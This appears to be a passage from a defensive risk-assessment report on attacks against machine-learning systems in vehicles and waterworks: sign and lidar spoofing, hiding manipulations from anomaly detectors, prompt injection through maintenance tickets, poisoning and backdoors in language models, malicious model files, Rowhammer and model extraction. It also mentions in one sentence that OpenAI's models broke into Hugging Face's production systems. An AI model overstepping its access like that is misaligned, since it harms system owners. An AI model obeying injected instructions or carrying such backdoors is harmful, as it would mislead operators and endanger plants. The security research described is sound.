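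In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They recreated the three published sticker attacks that had transferred between networks in physical tests, including Eykholt's, and built each on two substitute networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

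Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Errors in recreating the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the recreated attacks performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic networks.

The researchers found one likely cause by showing a car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once. If an attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, the sign stays hidden for the whole drive only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The memory helps an attacker who wants a car to see a false sign, because a sign that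 registers with probability 0.1 at each of those moments will register at least once in 65% of drives. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the weights.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. The cars' networks probably also differed too much from the substitutes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. For a risk assessment, the two complete successes matter more than the low average, because an attacker who knows which car is vulnerable has no reason to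 attack the others.

Even a successful attack on recognition may not change what a vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects more than 70% of the time had no effect once the full driving system, with its tracking, planning and control, was running. Assessors should therefore ask how often an attack changes the vehicle's braking or what appears on the operator's screen, and treat the success rate per image as preliminary.

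### Lidar, radar and several sensors at once

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t the delay, so a false reflection that arrives 100 nanoseconds early puts a point 15 metres too close. An attacker at the roadside can fire a laser in time with the sensor's scan and add enough false points to resemble an obstacle, or interfere with the scan so that a real object disappears. *ATLAS* (2026), a lidar benchmark unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, describes attackers who can inject thousands of points per frame. These attackers need to know the sensor's scan pattern, which is public, but not the weights of the network that interprets the points.

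The most worrying road test hid a real object from a vehicle's LiDAR. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, another NDSS 2025 paper, researchers attacked a vehicle driving at 60 km/h under widely used self-driving software. They began from 110 metres away and kept the object hidden until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres, which it covers in 1.2 seconds at that speed. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, but the attackers needed to know the timing of the target's scan. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used a cheaper method, adding and removing objects with ordinary flat mirrors, and included outdoor tests on an experimental vehicle.

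Manufacturers combine sensors partly so that data from one can reveal errors in another. In late fusion, the system processes each sensor's data separately and then compares the results. For example, it might accept an obstacle only if the bounding box from the lidar, projected onto the camera image, overlaps the one from the camera by more than a set fraction. This test rejects a false object that appears only in the lidar data, but an attacker can pass it by creating matching false objects for both sensors, and the agreement then makes the object look more credible.

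*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) contains the year's clearest measurement of attacks that coordinate false camera and lidar signals. The perception network reported the phantom as real in 342 of 400 attempts, or 85.5%. It accepted 176 of 200 phantom vehicles and 166 of 200 smaller phantoms. These figures count detections by the network, so they do not measure how often a car would have braked.

There is less physical evidence for attacks on several sensors at once. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited. They tested their own combined attack on an infrared-sensitive camera and a lidar in simulation. One exception is *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which used two small, cheap objects to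 hide a car from camera, lidar and radar simultaneously in tests with a real vehicle.

Extra sensors still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool all of them in the same place at the same time. But assessors should not multiply the sensors' separate chances of being fooled, because the attacker deliberately coordinates the errors. They are not independent, just as the errors of the forwarder's camera and driver are not independent in fog.

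### Hiding a manipulation from a plant's detector

In a waterworks, the network most attractive to an intruder may be the one that looks for intruders. Many such anomaly detectors are autoencoders, networks that learn from normal operation to reproduce their own inputs. The detector receives readings r₁ to rₙ, returns its reconstruction v₁ to vₙ, and calculates the average squared error:

E = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

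The network reproduces familiar combinations of inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reproduction error E stays above a threshold for long enough, the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who has already tampered with a pump therefore changes the inputs to lower E, whereas an attack on an image network changes them to raise the network's error.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) examines how much access an attacker needs. The attacker sits between the plant's controllers and its supervisory computer and rewrites readings on their way to the detector, while the controllers still receive the true values. In the constrained versions of the attack, the attacker can rewrite only the sensors connected to one controller, for example after a break-in at a single pumping station.

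A white-box attacker knows the detector's weights and threshold. Their program finds the reading that contributes most to E, tries other values within that sensor's normal range, and repeats until the alarm condition disappears or it runs out of attempts. A black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this type, and cannot test altered readings on it without risking an alarm. This attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. A third method, replay, sends old readings recorded during normal operation.

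The data came from a simulated water network with 43 variables (BATADAL) and from 82 sensors at WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The measure was recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

| Attacker | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
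| Black-box, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| White-box, rewrites one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box, rewrites one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Black-box, reads and rewrites one controller's sensors only | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who controls every sensor has little need for machine learning, since replaying old readings works at least as well as the other attacks. With fewer sensors, replay becomes risky because the old readings can contradict current ones, as when a replayed tank level does not match the current pump flow. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replay raised more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 variables. The more elaborate attacks avoid such contradictions. On WADI, rewriting only 4 of the 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. When all sensors were available, 16 hours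 of recorded traffic were enough for the black-box attacker to reduce recall to 0.24.

The detector's recall of 0.12 is the share of attacked time steps it flags, not the share of attacks it detects. WADI produces a reading every second, so the detector would still flag about 72 of the 600 time steps in a ten-minute manipulation. Operators might not react to those flags, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% the detector would also wrongly flag about 860 seconds on a normal day.

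Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at WADI and repeated five manipulations of the process. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none with either the white-box or the black-box concealment method. This confirms that a computer can generate the false readings fast enough, but the attacker in this test controlled all the sensors, and the researchers simulated the rewriting of the readings instead of breaking into the network.

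Later studies support the main finding without repeating the experiment exactly. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four detectors that do not use deep learning. Some of the attacks were very simple, such as replacing each sensor's readings with their average. This reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.06 for one detector, from 0.47 to 0.0005 for another and from 0.28 to 0 for a third. Constant values did not affect the fourth detector because it compared three sensors with each other and with their own readings 100 time steps apart. It missed the manipulation only when the attacker replayed recorded readings for all three sensors. With either kind of comparison removed, constant values defeated it too.

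Plants often use fixed rules as well as a learned detector. At SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore, one rule requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level drops to 500 mm or less. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that gradient-based changes alone had limited success against such rules. They added a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful candidates over many rounds, to find valve and pump states that passed both the rules and the detector. Their attacker was an insider who knew the detector's weights but could see only whether data passed the rules. The attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average at SWaT and WADI.

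Separate teams have therefore found the vulnerability in several types of detector. The exact figures are less certain, because these studies relied heavily on the same two scaled-down plants and one simulated network. A real plant may also have checks that the data don't capture, such as a pressure gauge that reports by a separate cable or a mechanic who can hear the pump.

### Instructions hidden in text

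A language model in a plant may take maintenance tickets, logs and manuals as input instead of sensor values. An attacker can then manipulate it with written text, without computing gradients. In prompt injection, someone places text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the model's owner intended the input only as information.

The weakness comes from how these models receive their input. A maintenance assistant gets its developer's instructions, the operator's question and the relevant tickets as one long sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow instructions from only some of them. But the same weights process the whole sequence, and the labels do not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a ticket. Training only makes the model less likely to follow them.

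Suppose a contractor's ticket about a pump contains an instruction for any AI assistant to describe vibration alarms as a known sensor fault. An operator later asks the assistant which pumps need attention. If the model follows the instruction, it leaves the failing pump out of its summary. This has the same effect as lowering the vibration reading, but the contractor doesn't have to tamper with a sensor.

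The attacker needs only a way to write something that the model will later read. Tickets may be open to every contractor and to anyone whose emails become tickets automatically. Outsiders can often write to logs without logging in, since many programs record the username from a failed login exactly as typed. A supplier's manual can contain text that software extracts but a person does not see, such as white letters on a white page. Assessors should therefore use the data-flow diagram to trace who can write to each collection of documents, as well as who can log in to the assistant.

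As with the forwarder's network, the possible harm depends on whether the assistant only advises or can also act. If it can close tickets or order parts, an injected sentence can trigger those actions directly. If it can change a setpoint, the value at which a controller tries to hold a pressure or flow, the attack can alter the physical process. An assistant that writes tickets can also pass the injected text on to other models that read them.

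Prompt injection is harder to measure than an evasion attack on numerical inputs. It has no equivalent of ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation, because a malicious ticket can be as ordinary in length and vocabulary as an honest one. Testers instead count how often a model carries out injected instructions in trial tasks. The result depends on the model, the wording and the number of attempts. If each injected ticket has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who submits 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When a test reports a success rate, assessors should therefore ask how many attempts it allowed and how many a real attacker could make before someone noticed.

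## Attacks on training data, model files and hardware, and theft of models

An attacker who changes a neural network itself may need access only once, while one who tampers with its inputs has to do so every time. Changes to the network cause wrong behaviour until the owner retrains it or restores its weights. Other attackers leave the network as it is and copy it, or use its answers to find out what data it was trained on.

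How feasible each attack is depends largely on what the attacker can access. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, links every type of attack to the conditions it requires. The system's owner rates from 0 to 1 how far each condition holds for one chosen attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The table follows a network from its training data to its answers. It lists the access each attack requires and also the traces it is likely to leave, because an attack that leaves few traces can go on for longer.

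| Stage | What an attacker can do | Access needed | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Teach the network wrong behaviour | A sensor, the data store or a labelling account | The altered records, if the owner keeps them |
| Downloading models and libraries | Run hidden code, or supply a corrupted network | An upload account or a publisher's stolen password | Unfamiliar files and outgoing connections |
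| Storing and updating weights | Replace the weights file | The file server or the supplier's update key | A changed checksum and a login record |
| Running on a chip | Change weights in memory | Permission to run a program on the same chip | Error counts, crashes or a sudden loss of accuracy |
| Answering queries | Copy the network or learn about its training data | Permission to submit inputs and see outputs | A log of unusual queries |

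### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the network learns wrong behaviour. In a waterworks, these data often come from the historian, a server that stores past sensor readings. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they can be corrupted. Someone may accidentally put readings from an attack in the archive of normal operation, by forgetting to label them or merging two exports carelessly. An intruder may also alter normal readings on the historian.

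The researchers tested 11 anomaly detectors on data from the SWaT water testbed. Each detector was trained on supposedly normal readings, but the researchers added attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the original number. For most detectors, 1% was about 2,800 records. The added readings most harmed detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours, probably because an attack looks normal once a similar one is in the training data. Four simpler detectors remained relatively stable, and the neural networks were in between. A detector's accuracy after clean training did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

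In another series of tests, random noise in the normal readings had little effect, but the researchers tried only one strength of noise. They also used clean data to set the alarm threshold and run the final test. In a real plant, the same careless export could contaminate all of these data, so the damage could be worse and harder to see.

Plants regularly retrain attack detectors to keep up with drift, which gives attackers another opportunity to corrupt them. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) considers an attacker who controls one or more sensors but cannot reach the historian, the database that stores the plant's readings. The attacker might want to report a low level in a full tank so that the controller lets it overflow. A sudden false reading would raise an alarm, and the plant retrains only on readings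 that raised none. The attacker therefore shifts the sensor's values gradually, and each retrained detector accepts a slightly larger deviation than the one before.

Let g be the detector's alarm score and τ its threshold. After retraining, the attacker needs

g(planned attack) ≤ τ,  g(poisoned readings) ≤ τ  and  g(normal readings) ≤ τ.

Poisoning the detector without making it reject normal readings is hard. A detector that has learned to accept a low reading from a full tank may start raising alarms during normal operation, which would alert the engineers. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested ten attacks on SWaT and found poisoned readings that met the conditions for only four of them. Kravchik and colleagues also gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, which a real attacker will usually lack.

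If an attacker slowly shifts a tank's level readings, the stored readings gradually stop matching the inflow and outflow. Owners who delete the training data after each retraining lose this evidence and are unlikely to find it in the model's weights.

### How a backdoor stays hidden

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the toy pump network has a third input, x₃, which is 1 when a valve reports a rare status code and 0 otherwise. During training, each record shifts its weight, w₃, in proportion to −(p − y)x₃. Ordinary records have x₃ = 0, so they leave w₃ at its starting value, say 0.

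An attacker now adds records of failing pumps with x₃ = 1 and the false label y = 0 (no failure). Training on these records lowers w₃. Consider a pump whose vibration is two standard deviations above normal and whose temperature is one above. Once w₃ reaches −3, the pump's score drops from 0.69 to 0.10 whenever the valve reports the code, but stays at 0.69 otherwise.

Testing on ordinary records would not reveal the backdoor. No test record contains the code, so the backdoored network gives the same answers as a clean one. Even if five of 10,000 test records contained the code, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. In a larger network, the backdoor may also slightly affect answers on ordinary records, but engineers would have trouble telling this effect from the normal variation between training runs.

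The toy network also suggests why the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share of the training data. If the training program adjusts the weights after every record with a step size of 0.1, and the ordinary records keep the other weights in place, about 115 poisoned records bring w₃ to −3. That number is the same whether ten thousand or ten million ordinary records lie between them, because ordinary records do not move w₃ back.

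Language models show a similar pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments, to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. 250 documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

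The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text, and the increase exceeded 200 in the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data. In a plant, this backdoor would mainly have disabled an assistant, because it did not leak data or make a model give subtly wrong advice.

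The researchers produced a more worrying behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model to a task. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning data. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

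Assessors should therefore not use 250 as a general threshold, because it applies to one simple behaviour in one family of models. Poisoning a network that reads vibration sensors could take far fewer records or far more. Assessors can make more use of the finding that a large training set offers little protection by itself. An assessor who writes that an attacker "would have to control 1% of the data" needs evidence for that figure.

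Access to labels matters as much as access to data. If someone walks in front of the forwarder and an employee then labels the person correctly in the uploaded images, the network learns nothing false. A labelling contractor could do more harm by mislabelling images, without going near the forest.

### Downloaded models and libraries

The forwarder's manufacturer probably didn't train its network from scratch. Engineers often download a network from a public site such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it on their own images, so the result may contain a backdoor that a stranger planted in the original. The downloaded file can also contain malicious code that runs on the computer that opens it.

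This risk is greatest with Python's pickle file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious file does its harm when it is loaded, before the network processes any images. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights. Yet *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files.

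Scanners catch some malicious files by checking for functions on a blocklist. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one of them by calling blocked functions indirectly. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a stricter loader that allows only approved functions. But the loader rejected at least one model in about 15% of the study's sample of repositories that offered models only in the pickle format, and some library developers disable it to keep such models working.

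GGUF files, which people often use to run language models on their own computers, also have weaknesses. They include a template that formats every conversation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows after the weights, in a part of the file that model software never reads. Checking the template on the day of the upload would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker only later changed it so that the model would ask users to run a command that started the program.

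Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the count includes only what one tool could recognise, and Düzgün publishes that tool. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were affected, since one person can download a file many times, and an equally poor sign that a model can be trusted. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a malicious copy of an OpenAI model reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number that the attackers had probably inflated.

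Public warnings do not stop people from using suspect models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged and found 22.1% of them in the code of at least one open-source project. None of the recurring patterns they analysed in that code included a check of where a model came from. The 22.1% measures exposure, not successful attacks, because scanners also flag harmless files. Kellas and colleagues had to read one popular model and its library by hand to establish that a warning about the model was false.

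### The LiteLLM case

Attackers can enter many organisations more directly through libraries, the ready-made code around a neural network. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many language models through the same interface. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of it on PyPI, the main public store of Python libraries. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through another compromised tool, the security scanner Trivy. The altered versions collected passwords and other credentials during installation and sent them to the attackers.

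PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then they had over 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so nearly half of all installations must have fetched the newest version automatically. Owners who had already set their systems to install a specific version did not receive the malware.

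The malware stole credentials but did not access anyone's weights. However, a stolen password for the manufacturer's training server would let an attacker poison the forwarder's images, and a stolen update key would let them send new weights to the whole fleet. An owner could detect the theft from the version number in the installation records or from connections to an unfamiliar address, but neither would show what the attackers later did with the credentials.

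Refusing all updates would create a different risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three flaws in Diffusers, a library with roughly seven million downloads a month. The library checked a model for unapproved code at one moment and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get code past the check. Hugging Face corrected this in May 2026, and an owner who kept the old version would still be exposed. The same article mentions that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own production systems that July. Even an honest publisher's file is therefore only as safe as the server that distributes it. (Signatures and records of a file's origin reduce this risk.)

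### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can change a model's weights after the computer has loaded them into memory, so the owner may run altered weights even after verifying every file. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program rapidly activates one row many thousands of times, which can make charge leak from nearby rows and flip bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

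The effect on a network depends on which bit flips. Many networks store weights as 16-bit numbers:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024),

where five bits hold the exponent E and ten hold the fraction F. The highest bit of E is worth 16, so turning it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In the pump network, the temperature weight of 0.8 would grow to about 52,000. The score would then be practically 1 whenever the bearing was even slightly warmer than usual and 0 whenever it was slightly cooler, whatever the vibration. A flip in a low bit of F would hardly matter.

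Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this attack on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found eight bits that they could flip and used four of them to attack five image-recognition networks. One flip in the highest exponent bit had these effects:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
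| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing among a thousand categories would achieve 0.1% accuracy. The figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight, but the average loss already exceeded 99% of the original accuracy after eight attempts. Two other flips changed fraction bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia models, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

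The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the network and get the network's weights into a vulnerable part of the processor's memory. This is plausible when several cloud customers share a processor, but much less so on the forwarder, where an intruder who could run programs would have easier ways to stop the machine.

The researchers switched off error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits that allow the processor to repair a single wrong bit. ECC would have stopped these attacks, but it reduces speed by up to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia recommended it as the main defence, but it did not remain an adequate defence for long. In *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the same university hammered the memory in a more effective pattern and produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as in 2025.

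On these processors, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it can miss three. With ECC on, the new attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour by causing double errors. The researchers also used multiple errors to gain full control of the computer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026. ECC is still worth having because it makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but an assessor can no longer assume it stops deliberate bit flips.

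A crash can be dangerous in a critical system. Recovery on a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes, during which a pump would get no warnings from its network. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory leaves useful traces, since the processor counts repaired bits and needs a reset after a double error. Without ECC, the owner may notice only that the network has become useless. The model file on disk is unchanged and passes every check, and reloading it removes the damage in memory along with most of the evidence.

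Planting a backdoor through bit flips is more difficult than ruining a network. The attacker needs particular bits to change, but *ROBBIN* cites earlier work in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable, at places that differ from chip to chip. *ROBBIN* (2026) also points out that unintended flips nearby can weaken the backdoor or reduce the network's ordinary accuracy, which might expose it. (Radiation and ageing parts flip bits too, but nobody chooses which ones.)

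### Copying a network through its answers

Model extraction means building a copy of a network from its answers to queries. The two-input pump network gives itself away in three. Its score p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

With both readings at their normal level, the score is 0.047 and the left side is −3, which is b. Raising the vibration by one standard deviation gives a score of 0.182 and a left side of −1.5, so w₁ is 1.5. Raising only the temperature gives w₂ in the same way. A single unit with five inputs would need six queries. An outsider who saw only whether the warning appeared could still find where it switches on by repeatedly halving the interval between a reading that triggers it and one that does not. Ten halvings locate that point to about a thousandth of the interval. Five such points in general position determine the whole boundary, which takes about 50 queries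 in total.

Such a simple count is not possible for deep networks. If a network has a million 16-bit weights and returns one 16-bit score per query, an exact copy would need roughly a million queries, because each answer can carry at most as much information as one weight. At one query a minute, that would take nearly two years. But attackers seldom need an exact copy. Foundjem and colleagues describe attackers using the answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly, as Microsoft's testers did with the cloud-resource model. The number of queries then depends on the task and on how closely the copy must match the original, so assessors should measure it on their own system.

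A copy of the model also makes evasion easier, because the attacker can work out how to alter an input in private instead of risking failed attempts at the plant. An exact copy gives a black-box attacker white-box knowledge, while inputs altered using an approximate copy may not work on the real network.

An attacker who can access the weights file does not need to query the model. The forwarder stores its weights on board, so a thief with an hour at the open cabinet may get an exact copy unless the manufacturer has encrypted the file. Opening the cabinet leaves signs of entry, whereas querying a rented machine may leave no trace in the owner's logs. On a plant network, extraction by query would be visible as combinations of readings that the process never produces, if someone records and examines them.

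### What the answers reveal about the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Networks often fit their training records better than new ones, so the attacker submits the record, calculates the penalty L from the score and the known outcome, and treats an unusually low penalty as a sign of membership. The simplest version takes one query per record, but the attacker must already have the record.

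How much the attacker learns depends on how well the penalty separates training records from other records. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a record was in the training data. If 30% of training records but only 1% of other records have a penalty as low as this one's, the probability rises to 77%. If the figures are 70% and 50%, it rises only to about 13%. Learning whether one minute of pump readings was in the training data is unlikely to matter much. But if a network was trained only on recordings from people with epilepsy, learning that someone's recording was used would reveal their diagnosis.

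In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct typical training data. The attacker adjusts an input step by step until the network gives a chosen answer with high confidence, much as in an evasion attack but without starting from a real reading. This takes no queries if the attacker has the weights. Otherwise the attacker has to estimate the gradient, which for a network with five inputs takes six queries per step, or 600 for 100 steps. For the pump, the result might be a set of readings that the network associates with a failing bearing. These readings may not match any actual event, and they may be physically impossible unless the attacker constrains the search.

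### Why plant records are worth stealing

Plant records help an attacker with several of the other attacks, though they may look less sensitive than medical records because they contain temperatures and flow rates instead of names. The slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied requires knowledge of a sensor's past values, since false readings have to resemble its normal cycle. The black-box attacker in the tests by Erba and colleagues also needed recorded traffic to hide a manipulation.

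The records also show when the tanks are nearly empty, how quickly operators respond to alarms and which readings usually change together. An attacker can use this to work out when a false reading would do the most harm and which other sensors could contradict it.

Copying the historian's database changes nothing in the plant, so the signs of theft are a large data transfer or an unusual login. A supplier who already receives daily exports for retraining may leave neither. An attack using the records may come months later, after the owner has deleted the logs of the theft. Operators can change a stolen password, but stolen records remain useful to an attacker for as long as the equipment stays in place, because the pumps and pipes behave much the same from year to year.

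## Testing and proving resistance to manipulated inputs

Published attacks show what can go wrong with neural networks in general, but an assessor needs to know how well a particular network resists them. To find out, testers search for an altered input that changes the network's answer, or use a program to prove that no change of a stated kind and size can do so.

Tests and proofs use the same definition. A network is robust at an input x, for changes up to ε, if it gives the same answer to every altered input x′ with

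|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

A cap on the ℓ∞ distance limits the largest change to any single input value. The other common measure is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A cap on ℓ₂ allows a large change to one value or small changes to many.

Finding one altered version of an input x that changes the network's answer shows that the network is not robust at x. Failing to find one does not prove that the network is robust there, because nobody can test every possible alteration.

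Robustness is different from correctness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture is perfectly robust but unreliable. Testers therefore report attacked accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

### Attacks designed for the defence

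Suppose the waterworks tries to remove small manipulations by rounding the vibration reading to the nearest half standard deviation before the two-input pump network receives it. A tester tries to hide a failing pump, with vibration at 2 and temperature at 1, by changing only the vibration reading. Rounding removes tiny changes, so the gradient is zero, a gradient attack does nothing, and the defence seems to work.

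An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in use. Here the attacker leaves out the rounding when calculating the gradient and puts it back when checking the result. The gradient now points towards lower vibration. A reading just below 1.75 rounds to 1.5, which lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.51 and removes the warning. The attacker needs a change of slightly more than 0.25, compared with about 0.26 without the rounding, so the defence defeated the test but made the network slightly easier to fool.

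Many published defences failed for this reason. Their inventors tested them with standard gradient attacks, which missed harmful inputs that still existed because the defences hid the gradient. Some inventors tried adaptive attacks, but other researchers later found better ones.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, shows how far scores can fall. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. For a defence called MeanSparse, accuracy under attack fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers replaced the step that obstructed the gradient with a smoother one, much as in the pump example. Another defence, which added a new component to an existing network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers crafted images on the existing network and used them against the defended one. A third fell from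 18.50% to 7.40% after testers added another gradient attack and 30 restarts of a random search.

Attacked accuracy is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Assessors can use two checks to spot a test that was too weak. A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one, because the white-box attacker knows more. If ε is large enough to replace the whole image, attacked accuracy should fall to zero. A test that fails either check probably missed many harmful inputs.

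According to RobustBench, adaptive evaluations are very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so the leaderboard restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. This work may be getting easier, though. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own, which it describes as challenging even for expert researchers. Assessors should not assume that an attacker would need a specialist to design an adaptive attack.

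### Accuracy with and without an attack

Most published figures come from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 categories, respectively, and ImageNet contains larger images in 1,000 categories. The table combines the leaderboard's figures from April 2026 with averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended networks. The attack is AutoAttack, or a stronger one where the leaderboard lists one. A change of 8/255 moves each brightness value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

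| Images | Network | Largest change | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best defended | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Best defended | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Average of 30 defended | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of 20 defended | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% |

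The first two rows are an unfair comparison of accuracy on unaltered images. The defended network is only about one percentage point less accurate, but it is much larger, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best undefended network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, and the best defended one makes about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match each defended network with an undefended one of the same design, the defended networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

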